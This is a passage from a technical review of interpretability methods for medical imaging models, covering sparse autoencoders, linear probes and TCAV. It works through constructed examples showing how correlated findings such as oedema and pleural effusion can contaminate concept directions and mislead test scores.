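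For neuron 242, the five best terms all contained the word "calcification", and the five images that activated it most all showed several calcifications. For neuron 451, four of the five best terms mentioned breast implants, and four of the top five images showed implants. The implant result is weaker than it looks because half of the 84 images in that test showed implants. A neuron unrelated to implants would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time, and the layer contains hundreds of neurons.

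Salahuddin and colleagues found more mammography terms in a network trained on mammograms than in one trained on everyday photographs. In the main comparison, however, they named each network's neurons with that network's own image and text encoders. The photograph network's two encoders had never been trained together, so they may have matched images to terms poorly. Salahuddin and colleagues also counted a concept as encoded if its similarity to a neuron was at least the layer's average. Some similarities always reach the average, so even an untrained network would count as encoding some concepts.

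The naming method does not control for co-occurring findings. If mammograms with calcifications also tended to show scars from earlier surgery, the method could give the name "calcification" to a neuron that responded only to the scars.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a representation

Single neurons are often hard to name because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. This works if few features occur in any one image. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120° apart. An image with only the first feature has the representation $(1, 0)$, whose dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero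 leaves 1, 0 and 0, which identifies the feature.

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from a frozen model's representations, without any concept labels. For a representation $a$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns $a$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The second step, the decoder, has one fixed direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get $\hat{a}$, a reconstruction of the original representation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

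$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises every unit of activation, so the autoencoder learns to represent each image with only a few features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

This penalty can lead training to merge correlated findings into one feature. Suppose two findings always appear together, and their directions are at right angles and have length 1. If each feature's direction also has length 1, representing the pair with two separate features takes $1 + 1 = 2$ units of activation. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the representation equally well with only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours the single feature. When the findings sometimes occur apart, the outcome depends on how often they do.

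Once the features have been learned, a researcher can name each one by correlating its activation with existing labels, describing the images that activate it most, or comparing its decoder direction with a vision-language model's embeddings of medical terms.

### Features of chest radiographs

*MEDSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest radiographs, using CheXpert images. The autoencoder expanded the 512 numbers MedCLIP produces for each image into 8,192 features, of which about 16 were active for a typical image. Its reconstruction captured 98% of the variance, although about 30% of the features were never active.

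To see whether each feature matched a single finding, they correlated its activation with each of the 14 CheXpert labels. They divided the absolute correlations by their sum to get shares $p_j$ and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

$H$ is 0 for a feature that correlates with one label only and about 3.8 for a feature that correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 for the sparse features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's original neurons. This improvement is small, equivalent to a feature correlating equally with about 4.8 labels instead of 5.2. Part of the spread comes from correlations between the labels, since even a perfect effusion detector would correlate with oedema if the two findings were correlated in the images.

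Renzulli and colleagues then had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, name each feature from the images that activated it most. They tested each name by having MedGemma use it to pick out activating images from a balanced set, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 sparse features with distinct names but for only two of the original neurons. These counts are not a fair comparison because the sparse autoencoder had 16 times as many units, but the distribution of accuracies also favoured the sparse features. Shuffling the names among the features lowered accuracy, so the names describe something in the images.

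The shuffled control cannot show that a name identifies the right finding. About half of the 21 names combine several findings, or a finding with a device. Four of them combine an enlarged heart with oedema or congested blood vessels, and another is "Right-sided pleural effusion with pulmonary edema". Any one of the findings in such a name could make the feature activate.

Correlating features with labels can even give a feature the wrong name. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 300 have oedema, 400 have an effusion and 210 have both. Suppose also that a feature is active only in the 100 patients who have an effusion on both sides of the chest. Heart failure often causes this pattern, so 90 of the 100 also have oedema. The feature has a correlation of 0.41 with the effusion label and 0.44 with the oedema label, so a researcher who names features by their strongest correlation will call it an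 oedema feature. But it is inactive in all 90 patients who have oedema without an effusion. Renzulli and colleagues correlated their features with one label at a time, which cannot detect this mistake.

### Features of CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They examined BiomedParse, a model trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. The autoencoders reconstructed BiomedParse's representations with an $R^2$ of up to 0.941 and DINOv3's with up to 0.841.

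In anatomical classification tasks, the full representations gave an AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Ten sparse features recovered 87.8% of that performance for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages overstate how well the features replace the full representations, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5, which is 55% of 0.907. The BiomedParse figure corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80, or 73% of the full representation's advantage over guessing.

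For comparison, the autoencoders reconstructed the random representations of an untrained copy of BiomedParse with an $R^2$ of up to 0.915, but the AUC reached only 0.606 to 0.651. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are medically meaningful.

Wesp and colleagues scored each feature by checking whether the ten images that activated it most contained the same organs, and compared the result with random sets of ten images. This comparison controls for organs that appear in many slices, but not for organs that appear together because they are close to each other. For example, the top images for a feature that responds only to the liver will often also contain the stomach and spleen.

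The named features covered the type of scan, the imaging plane, anatomy and demographics. MedGemma picked the right description from five candidates for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, where guessing would give about 20. But Wesp and colleagues note that the dataset excludes pathological cases, so these results do not show that either model encodes signs of disease.

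In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts of disease as well as anatomy in Merlin, an abdominal CT model. They named each sparse feature after the medical term whose text embedding was most similar to the feature's decoder direction. They then used MedGemma to compare the terms for a patient's active features with that patient's radiology report and mark each term as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. The method produces a score for every scan, whereas many earlier studies of sparse autoencoders relied on hand-picked examples.

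The scores were low. For the 25 most active concepts, the median share of aligned terms was about 0.30 to 0.35 on the MerlinPlus collection and below 0.1 on AbdomenAtlas 3.0, where the median share of unaligned terms was above 0.8. Haque and colleagues think differences in the reports explain part of this gap, because a term counts as unaligned when the report omits a finding visible in the scan.

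A report can also support a wrong name. Patients with severe fluid overload may have both a pleural effusion and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). If a feature that responds to the effusion is named "ascites", a report that mentions both will still support the name. Scoring the same terms against other patients' reports would also have helped, because some terms suit almost any abdominal scan.

### What to compare a score with

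A probe's score is hard to interpret without a much simpler method to compare it with, such as probing an untrained network. Li and colleagues used probes to predict which patients would develop certain diseases within five years. The AUC was 0.753 with GreenRFM's frozen representation and about 0.59 with a network that had no pre-training.

For a probe, the equivalent of shuffling names is to shuffle the labels between patients, fit the probe again and score it against the shuffled labels. The AUC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher value suggests that the training and test sets include images of the same patients, and that the probe has learned to recognise them. But shuffling removes the labels' correlation with every finding, not just the one being tested. An oedema probe that actually detects effusions will therefore easily beat this baseline, and it will usually beat the untrained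 network too.

A probe on the raw pixels, or on a heavily reduced copy of the image, shows how well a concept can be predicted without any network. A large effusion turns the lower part of the lung white, so even a crude probe might detect it. A metadata probe uses facts such as age, sex and the type of scanner. Hospitals often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so the type of machine alone can help predict many findings.

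None of the studies in this section reports a raw-pixel probe among its main results. The closest thing to a metadata baseline is in a test by Li and colleagues on 190 patients with liver cancer. They trained whole networks, rather than probes, to predict whether the tumour had invaded small blood vessels. A logistic regression on clinical variables had an AUC of 0.582, and a network using only the images had 0.647. GreenRFM, using both images and clinical data, reached 0.711 (95% confidence interval 0.591 to 0.835). The lower end of that interval is barely above the AUC for clinical variables alone.

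For correlated findings, the most relevant baseline predicts one finding from the labels of the others. Among the 1,000 imaginary patients above, 70% of those with oedema have an effusion, compared with 27% of those without it. The effusion label alone therefore predicts oedema with an AUC of 0.71. An oedema probe that scores 0.71 on these patients may only be detecting effusions.

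## Why does a probe for one concept respond to another?

Consider a constructed set of 1,000 chest X-rays. Of these, 100 show pulmonary oedema, 100 show a pleural effusion, and 90 show both:

| | Effusion | No effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 90 | 10 |
| No oedema | 10 | 890 |

Suppose that a probe sold as an oedema detector ignores oedema and outputs 1 if there is an effusion and 0 if there is none. It agrees with the oedema label on 980 of the 1,000 images. Because ties count half, the AUC of a yes-or-no score is the average of two shares, the oedema cases that score 1 and the other images that score 0:

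$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{90}{100} + \tfrac{890}{900}\right) \approx 0.94$$

The same probe gives a score of 1 to all 100 images that show an effusion, so its AUC for oedema among those images is 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUC is also 0.5 among the 900 images without an effusion.

The error shows up only in the 20 discordant cases, all of which the probe gets wrong. On the other 980 images, an effusion detector and an oedema detector give identical results. A small test set may contain no discordant cases. If a researcher draws 100 images at random from a large population with these proportions, there is a 13% chance that none is discordant and a 37% chance that none shows oedema without an effusion.

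Training can easily produce an oedema probe that responds to effusions. Suppose the frozen model represents effusions perfectly but oedema only vaguely, so that the best direction for oedema itself mislabels 30 of the 1,000 images. Using the effusion direction to predict oedema mislabels 20. Training to minimise errors on the oedema labels will therefore select the effusion direction, or a mixture of the two if that makes even fewer errors.

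### When there are no discordant cases

If the 20 discordant images are missing, the oedema labels and the effusion labels are identical. The probes for the two concepts are then trained on exactly the same data, so nothing in the data can make their directions differ. No method can separate the two concepts from these data alone, so it would not help to change the loss function, use a more flexible probe or add 10,000 images in which the two labels match.

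Some patients have a large effusion with mild oedema and others the reverse, so an unsupervised method might find separate directions for the two findings in the model's representations. But a researcher could not use the labels to identify which direction was oedema. That would take outside information, such as images from another hospital that show only one of the findings, or knowledge of where each finding appears in the chest.

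This limit helps explain why the directions for "red" and "triangle" became nearly identical when Nicolson and colleagues made the two concepts always occur together. Their network had also trained on images with that pattern, so it may never have learned to distinguish the concepts. In a medical audit, the two problems can occur separately. A model that has learned to separate oedema from effusion will still seem to confuse them if every case in the auditing dataset has both or neither.

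### A linear model with two concepts

Most collections have some discordant cases, and a small constructed model shows how far a probe goes wrong when they are merely scarce. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 if an image shows the first or second concept and 0 if it does not. Each concept appears in half the images, and their correlation is $\rho$. The representation has two activations:

$$a_1 = s_1 c_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad a_2 = s_2 c_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

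The strength $s_1$ is how far the first concept moves the representation along the first axis, and $s_2$ is the corresponding distance for the second concept. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ stand for everything else that varies between images. They have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and are independent of each other and of the concepts.

This imaginary network represents the two concepts separately, on perpendicular axes. The correct direction for the first concept is $(1, 0)$, so any mixing must come from how the direction is fitted.

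A least-squares probe chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $(c_1 - w \cdot a - b)^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $\mathrm{Cov}(a, a)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(a, c_1)$. A label that is 1 half the time has a variance of 1/4, and the covariance of the two labels is $\rho/4$, so the equation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{4}s_1^2 + \sigma^2 & \tfrac{1}{4}\rho s_1 s_2 \\ \tfrac{1}{4}\rho s_1 s_2 & \tfrac{1}{4}s_2^2 + \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 \\ \tfrac{1}{4}\rho s_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

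Solving it and dividing one weight by the other gives

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{\rho\, s_2\, \sigma^2}{s_1\left[\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2^2\,(1 - \rho^2)\right]}$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.6$, $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Of 1,000 images, 400 show both concepts, 400 show neither, 100 show only the first, and 100 show only the second. The fraction's numerator is 2.4 and its denominator is 3.56, so the probe for the first concept gives the second axis 0.67 times the weight it gives the first. But the second concept moves the representation four times as far as the first, so adding it to an image raises this probe's score 2.7 times as much as adding the first concept does. On average, the probe scores images with only the second concept higher than images with only the first.

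Logistic regression would give different numbers, but it would also put positive weight on the second axis whenever the correlation is positive and the first axis is noisy.

The other common direction is the difference of means, the average representation with the first concept minus the average without it. The second concept appears in a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the images with the first concept and $(1-\rho)/2$ of the images without it. These shares differ by $\rho$, so the difference of means is

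$$d = (s_1,\; \rho s_2) = (1,\; 2.4)$$

This direction's weight on the second axis is 2.4 times its weight on the first, and adding the second concept moves the score 9.6 times as far as adding the first. The second concept contaminates this direction much more than it contaminates the probe's.

The same formulas explain why directions for mutually exclusive concepts tend to point away from each other. If $\rho$ is negative, so is the weight on the second axis. Nicolson and colleagues noted that their direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green", and attributed this to how the network had encoded the colours. Three equally common colours that exclude each other have a pairwise correlation of −0.5, so fitting the directions could produce some of this effect even if the network encoded each colour on its own axis.

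High cosine similarity is ambiguous for the same reason. In the constructed example, the two least-squares directions have a cosine similarity of 0.66 and the two differences of means 0.97, although the network's own axes are at right angles. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted difference-of-means directions to a network trained on celebrity portraits. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had very similar directions. They attribute this partly to the network's overlapping representations and partly to fitting each concept without regard to the others. The similarities alone cannot show how much each contributes.

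### Noise, penalties and faint concepts

The table below varies the noise and keeps the other values from the example. Each entry is the second concept's effect on the score divided by the first concept's effect.

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Least-squares probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

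As the noise vanishes, the probe's weight on the second axis falls to zero, because the first axis alone then shows for certain whether the first concept is present. The difference of means keeps its weight on the second axis, because it measures how the average image changes when the first concept is present, and the second concept is part of that change. With very heavy noise, the probe and the difference of means point in the same direction.

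To keep probes from memorising a small example set, researchers often fit them with a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights. In the equation for $w$, the penalty adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the matrix, where the noise variance is also added. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) notes that adding Gaussian noise has the same effect as such a penalty. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a penalty of $\lambda = 9$ therefore gives the result for $\sigma^2 = 10$ in the table, and the second concept moves the score 7.6 times as far as the first instead of 2.7 times. A penalty may well improve the AUC on new images, but it also makes the probe rely more on the correlated concept.

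Faint concepts suffer most. Multiplying the ratio of the weights by $s_2/s_1$ gives the ratio of the effects,

$$\frac{w_2 s_2}{w_1 s_1} = \frac{\rho\, s_2^2\, \sigma^2}{s_1^2\left[\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2^2\,(1 - \rho^2)\right]}$$

which grows with the inverse square of $s_1$. If the first concept is half as strong ($s_1 = 0.5$), the ratio rises from 2.7 to 10.8.

The contamination is also very uneven. In the original example, adding the first concept moves the second concept's probe score only 3% as far as adding the second concept does. If a large effusion changes the representation greatly and early oedema changes it only slightly, the effusion probe may barely respond to oedema while the oedema probe mostly detects effusions. A good result for one probe is therefore weak evidence that the other works.

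### Perfect separation is not enough

The least-squares probe becomes clean when the noise vanishes, but other probes may not. A max-margin classifier, for example, chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can use a correlated concept even when the target concept's own features classify every example correctly. This happens if the correlated features also separate the labels among the examples nearest the clean boundary.

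A constructed example with four kinds of image, centred on zero, shows how:

| Concepts in the image | Representation | Distance from boundary, first axis only | Distance from boundary, both axes equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| First only | $(3, -1)$ | 3 | 1.41 |
| Second only | $(-3, 1)$ | 3 | 1.41 |
| Neither | $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The first activation is positive exactly when the first concept is present, so a probe that reads only this axis makes no errors. But the classifier weights the two axes equally because this increases the smallest distance between a case and the decision boundary from 1 to 1.41. Although the training set includes discordant cases, they don't prevent this contamination because they are easy enough that the contaminated probe classifies them all correctly. A hospital's data might look like this if patients with only one of two findings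 tended to have a severe form of it.

Kumar and colleagues worked with text models, but their proof applies to any kind of representation. It also covers logistic regression without a penalty, which approaches the max-margin direction when trained long enough on perfectly separable data. Such data are common in probing. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, each on 100 everyday photographs, and every probe separated its training images perfectly. They attribute this to the layer having far more activations than there were images. Perfect separation in training therefore does not show that the concept is free of noise.

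### Detecting a concept and representing it

A probe's weights can also contain something unrelated to the concept. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with a signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second activation contains no signal, but its weight is as large as the first's because subtracting it cancels the disturbance. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Learning how to explain neural networks* gives the general rule that the best weight vector is perpendicular to the disturbance, so the disturbance largely determines the vector's direction.

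Changing $d$ does not change this probe's score, but moving the representation along the probe's direction changes both $s$ and $d$. The signal moves the representation along $(1, 0)$ and the disturbance along $(1, 1)$, so a step of $(1, -1)$ adds two units of signal and removes one unit of disturbance. If $s$ were an effusion and $d$ the exposure of the X-ray, moving along the "effusion direction" would change the exposure too. This is a problem for TCAV, which requires a step that changes only the concept, but not for probing for presence, which only requires a score that $d$ does not affect.

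In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) distinguish a filter, the weight vector that best predicts the label from the activations, from a pattern, the vector that best predicts the activations from the label. They prove that for yes-or-no labels, the pattern equals the difference between the two classes' mean activations. In the suppressor example, the pattern is $(1, 0)$, the correct direction, as long as the disturbance is unrelated to the concept.

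That condition fails when the disturbance is a correlated finding. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed turning a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) applies this method to a case with two features, where it correctly gives the suppressor no importance. In the two-concept model above, however, the same multiplication turns the probe's direction $(1, 0.67)$ into $(1, 2.4)$, which makes the contamination worse. Pahde and colleagues prove that patterns resist added noise, but their proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the concept labels, and they leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

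### How TCAV turns a small error into a perfect score

Suppose the diagnosis in the two-concept model depends only on the second concept, with the logit equal to $a_2$. The logit's gradient is $(0, 1)$ for every image. The response along the correct direction for the first concept, $(1, 0)$, is zero because the logit does not depend on that concept.

The least-squares probe gives a different result. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is $(0.83, 0.56)$, so the response is 0.56 for every image. Since this is positive, the TCAV score for the first concept is 1, the highest possible.

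Making the probe more accurate barely reduces the error in the TCAV score. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weight on the second axis falls to 0.009 times the weight on the first, but the score is still 1 because the response is still positive for every image and TCAV counts only the signs of the responses, not their size. The error would disappear from the score only if the weight on the second axis became so small that random variation between example sets sometimes reversed its sign.

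A contaminated direction can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the first concept lowers the model's output for the diagnosis, and the gradient is $(-0.5, 1)$. The response along the correct direction is −0.5, so the TCAV score should be 0. Along the probe's direction, the response is about $0.83 \times (-0.5) + 0.56 = 0.14$, so the score is 1. A researcher would report that the first concept always raises the output when it actually lowers it.

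The usual significance test does not catch this, because all the refitted directions share the contamination and score 1.

Kim and colleagues mention that a different score could account for the size of the response. In the first example, that score would be 0.56 for the first concept and 0.99 for the second. The ranking would be right, but the first concept, which the model ignores, would still appear more than half as influential as the second, the only one it uses. Using the difference of means would raise the first concept's score to 0.92.

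Pahde and colleagues show that TCAV can fail even without correlation between concepts. They built a two-dimensional example in which the concept lies along $(1, 1)$ and the classifier has weights $(1, -1)$, so adding the concept does not change the classifier's output. They then added noise along a line and varied the line's angle. The probe's direction tilted away from the noise, and the sensitivity measured along it depended on the angle, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero. Because the classifier is linear, every image has the same sensitivity to a given direction, so a slight tilt is enough to push the TCAV score to 0 or 1.

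### Why the test set hides the error

Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test images. The concepts are then about equally correlated in both sets, so a probe scores higher on the test images if it uses the correlation. The next table compares how well four directions from the two-concept model detect the first concept, assuming normally distributed noise with variance 1.

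| Direction | AUC, correlation 0.6 | AUC, correlation 0 | AUC, second concept held constant | AUC, discordant cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis only (correct) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Least-squares probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Second axis only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On the ordinary test set, where the concepts have a correlation of 0.6, the correct direction has the lowest AUC of the four. Even a direction that responds only to the wrong concept scores higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.76. A researcher who chose between methods by their test AUC would pick the least-squares probe, which predicts best in patients like these but represents the concept poorly. When the concepts are uncorrelated in the test set, the correct direction has the highest AUC, and the other three keep their order.

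A larger test set or cross-validation (repeating the split and averaging the results) would only measure the misleading AUC more precisely. Testing at another hospital may not help either if the correlation comes from the disease, as it does for oedema and effusion in heart failure. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much accuracy can come from associated features alone. Probes they trained without any example of the target concept still averaged 74%, against 81% for standard probes.

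A quick check is to score the probe against the other concept's labels. In the constructed model, the least-squares probe for the first concept detects the second with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the first. An AUC above 0.5 on the second concept would not by itself show a fault. Because the two concepts occur together, even the correct direction for the first predicts the second with an AUC of 0.66.

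Nicolson and colleagues' formal definition of entanglement does not account for this. Under that definition, a direction is entangled with a second concept if every example image with that concept scores higher than every example image without it, which means an AUC of 1. The probe with an AUC of 0.97 therefore does not count as entangled. But a direction that responds only to the first concept could count as entangled if the two concepts always occurred together in the examples. Holding the first concept constant in the comparison avoids both problems.

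Kumar and colleagues propose a test that uses the discordant cases directly. They divide the images into four groups according to the two labels and measure accuracy in the groups where the labels disagree. They then train a clean classifier on images that all have the same value of the other label, so that it cannot benefit from the correlation. Their spuriousness score compares the two accuracies on the discordant cases:

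$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean classifier}}\right|$$

In the constructed model, the least-squares probe is right on 80% of all images and the clean classifier on 69%. On the discordant cases, the clean classifier is still 69% accurate, but the probe's accuracy drops to 24%, which gives a spuriousness score of 0.65. Kumar and colleagues checked their spuriousness score on a synthetic text task, where they could change the unwanted concept and measure the change in a classifier's predicted probability. The correlation between that change and the score was 0.83.

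It is hard to find enough discordant cases. Among the 100 effusion images in the opening example, 90 show oedema and 10 do not. If a probe gives these images graded scores unrelated to oedema, its AUC for oedema will fall between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of such samples. An AUC of 0.65 among these images would therefore not show that the probe detects oedema, even though the full collection has 1,000 images.

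## How wrong do probes go in practice?

In the two-concept model, a concept's direction can mostly reflect a correlated finding while the test AUC stays high. To find out whether this happens in trained networks, researchers need cases where they know more about the right answer than they usually do with hospital images. One group drew its own images and later re-examined a published use of concept directions in skin cancer. Another used photographs in which annotators had outlined every object.

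### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues' coloured shapes come from a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which each image contains four simple objects. In the version they used to study entanglement, each object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is solid, spotted or striped. A small network with six convolutional layers is trained to identify every combination of two or three properties in an image, such as "red triangles" or "striped blue squares". There are 69 classes when all combinations are allowed, and an image usually belongs to several.

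They made three versions of the collection and trained a network on each. In the first, every combination is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles, and only triangles, are red. For each concept they fitted 30 directions, each with a different set of random images as negatives, and averaged the cosine similarities.

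The directions for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first version, slightly similar in the second, and nearly identical in the third. The scores along each direction changed in the same way. In the first version, triangle images scored about as high along the "red" direction as random images did, but in the other two they scored higher.

The high TCAV score of "red" for "striped triangles" comes from the second version. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for that class across several layers.

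The example images must have contributed to the high score for "red". Each positive example shows four red objects whose shapes and textures occur in that version of the collection. In the second version, the only red objects are triangles, so every positive example shows four red triangles. A direction that responded to triangles and ignored colour could have separated most of these images from random ones.

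The directions for different colours, which are mutually exclusive, pointed away from each other less strongly in a larger version with six colours than in the version with three. For $k$ equally common colours, the correlation between two colour labels is $-1/(k-1)$, so it weakens from −0.5 with three colours to −0.2 with six. The fitting alone would therefore produce the weaker opposition, whatever the network does with colour.

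### Does the network ignore red?

Nicolson and colleagues doubt that the network uses red for this class, because it recognised striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them. A network that required red would have missed the images where the striped triangles were all green or blue.

This rules out a network that needs red, but not one that uses red as evidence for a triangle. For example, a network could give an object 10 points for stripes, 6 for being a triangle and 6 for being red, subtract 13, and report a striped triangle if the total is positive.

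| Object | Total | Network's answer | Occurs in the second version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red striped triangle | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Blue striped triangle | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Red solid triangle | −1 | No | Yes |
| Blue striped square | −3 | No | Yes |
| Red striped square | 3 | Yes (wrong) | No |

The imaginary network is right about every object that can occur, although it gives red as much weight as the triangle shape. Its only mistake is on an object that appears in neither the training nor the test images. Perfect accuracy on these images therefore cannot show that a network ignores red.

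Such a network is plausible. Probes easily detect colours in every layer of Nicolson and colleagues' network, but they detect shapes less well in an early layer. In the second version, red is an easy cue that always indicates a triangle, and training gives the network no reason to avoid it. The network does have to distinguish red triangles from blue ones, since these are separate classes, so it could ignore red when detecting striped triangles, but it doesn't have to.

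The TCAV score could be high because the "red" direction partly represents "triangle" or because the network partly relies on red. Synthetic images would make it easy to tell these apart. One could show the network red striped squares and see whether it predicts striped triangles, or refit the "red" direction with red objects of every shape and see whether the score stays high. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment supports the weaker claim that a TCAV score for an entangled direction is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

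### Probes that never saw their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for the same problem in everyday photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained to classify them. They chose 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings.

The experiment for the concept "horse" starts with an ordinary probe trained on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. This probe is run on further photographs without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing a horse. A second probe is then trained with these 50 false positives, relabelled "horse", as its positive examples and the original 50 negatives as its negative examples. Both probes are tested on 100 new photographs with horses and 100 without.

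The second probe was trained without any images of horses. Such probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The false positives show which features were available to the second probes. Those for "car" tended to show roads and buildings, those for "building" sky, and those for "dog" other animals. Roads are part of a car's usual surroundings, whereas other animals resemble dogs because they share features such as fur and four legs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, so the 74% covers both surroundings and resemblance. Both problems arise with clinical findings, since a chest drain accompanies a pneumothorax and consolidation resembles atelectasis.

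The result shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any example of the concept. It does not show that ordinary probes rely on the same cues, because two probes can agree on most images for different reasons. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore also compared the probes' directions. The ordinary direction and its false-positive counterpart had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, and 0.54 for the most similar pair of different concepts.

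Some of the 0.62 comes from the procedure. The second probe's positive examples were images that scored high along the first probe's direction. The two probes also share their negatives, which can create similarity by itself. If we subtract the average of one set of random images from the averages of two other sets of the same size, the two resulting directions are meaningless, but in a high-dimensional space their cosine similarity will be close to 0.5 because both contain the sampling error of the subtracted average. Real concepts add a signal that makes this error matter less, so we cannot tell from this calculation how much of the 0.62 is artificial. A probe trained on randomly chosen photographs labelled "horse", with the same 50 negatives, would be a fairer baseline than sinks and toilets.

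### Measuring alignment instead of accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define alignment as how well a direction captures the intended concept, and they propose three kinds of measure for it. To measure hard accuracy, the most direct of these, they keep the object, replace the rest of the photograph with a random image that lacks the concept, and test the probe again. If the probe was relying on pasture to detect horses, its accuracy should fall.

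A linear probe's output is a sum. Activations in a convolutional layer form a grid that roughly follows the image, so each grid cell adds its own term to the sum. The segmentation score is the share of the positive terms' total that comes from cells inside the object's outline.

Augmentation robustness asks how much a change that leaves the concept intact moves the representation along the concept direction. If $\Delta_i$ is the resulting change in the representation of image $i$ and $v$ has length 1, then

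$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta_i|}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

The changes include flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing the background. $R$ is 1 if the change is perpendicular to the direction and 0 if it runs exactly along it.

The next table compares three ways of fitting a direction with 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The probe in the last column was trained using outlines and rewarded for placing its positive contributions on the object.

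| Measure | Ordinary probe | Difference of means | Probe trained on outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original photographs | 0.829 | 0.804 | 0.633 |
| Hard accuracy (new backgrounds) | 0.551 | 0.535 | 0.590 |
| Segmentation score | 0.161 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Robustness to new backgrounds | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.990 |

The drop from 0.829 to 0.551 is the best evidence in the study that ordinary probes depend on the surroundings. But an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks odd, and the network may represent the object itself less well as a result. Even the probe trained on outlines reached only 0.590. Pasting horses from one pasture onto another would show how much of the drop comes from the pasting itself.

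The other two measures, segmentation and robustness, are hard to interpret without a baseline. Some of the objects cover as little as 1% of the image, so a probe that spread its contributions evenly would also have a low segmentation score. A cell in a late layer also draws on a wide area of the photograph and may respond to an object outside its own position. On robustness, even a direction chosen at random would score about 0.997, because this layer has about 100,000 activations for images of the usual size, and nearly all directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to any given one. The ordinary probe's 0.938 is poor by comparison. The new backgrounds change its output about 25 times as much as they would change the output of a random direction.

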